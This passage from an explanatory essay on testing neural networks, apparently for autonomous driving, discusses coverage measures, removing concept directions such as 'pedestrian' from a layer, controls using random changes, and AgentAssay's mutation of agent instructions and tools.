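The same review describes a more promising result for input domain coverage, which does not measure neurons. It uses a second network to learn the main features of the test inputs, then counts which combinations of features the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. But because it is a form of combinatorial coverage, it describes the inputs and not what the policy's decisions depend on.

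### Changing groups of weights and internal concepts

In the two-unit network, changing both units together reveals an effect that 28 separate changes missed. If the tester multiplies both outputs by the same factor, the second car no longer brakes at x = 1 when the factor is below about 0.42. The scenario then covers the network's response to obstacles, and the tester learns how far that response can weaken before the car fails to brake.

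These two units are easy to interpret because the network has only one input. In a larger network, the tester has to find the units that work together. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) estimate how important each part of a network is and use this to judge how varied a test set is. This at least directs the tester to the parts that matter, but the tester still has no name for what each one does.

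A tester could instead start from a named concept, such as a pedestrian. One way is to record a layer's outputs for many images with pedestrians and many without, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, a pattern of changes across the layer that goes with pedestrians. The tester then reruns a scenario with that pattern removed from the layer's outputs. If the car no longer brakes, the scenario covers the concept.

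This would avoid much of the difficulty with single weights. Each change has a name, a direction can include units that can compensate for one another, and the network needs no retraining. Twenty concepts at seven strengths would take 140 altered networks, about three times as many as the planner experiment used.

The name may be wrong. If most pedestrians in the images are in towns, the direction may also represent buildings or low speed limits. The car might then drive differently because the network no longer responds to the town. The tester can check this with images of towns without pedestrians, but can't rule out every such coincidence. Removing a pattern can also produce combinations of outputs that no real image would cause, so the car may behave strangely because the network no longer works properly.

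Comparing the result with random changes of the same size helps to separate these explanations. If removing random patterns stops the car from braking as often as removing the pedestrian direction does, the result is not evidence that the direction has anything to do with pedestrians. This comparison matters because random changes in *TensorMutation* came fairly close to matching a method designed to imitate real faults.

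Ahmed and colleagues cite research that found interpretable ways to edit the weights of image generators, which is some evidence that networks contain directions with a recognisable meaning. It doesn't establish that a driving network represents pedestrians in one direction, or that tests covering more concepts would find more faults. The record of neuron coverage is a reason to measure the link between concept coverage and faults found before relying on it.

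Testers can also change named parts outside the network. *AgentAssay* (2026) does this for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. It changes the instructions, the tools, the model or the context, one at a time. Like a cost weight, an instruction has a stated meaning, and the tester can change it without retraining anything. But a change in the agent's behavior isn't always a sign of a good test. For example, if the agent behaves differently when *AgentAssay* replaces "Summarize the document" with "Condense the document", it may simply be oversensitive to wording.

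Driving systems can also have named parameters outside the network, such as LAV's braking threshold. A tester can measure parameter coverage of that threshold without understanding the learned weights, but the result doesn't explain why the network misclassified a red truck as a red light.
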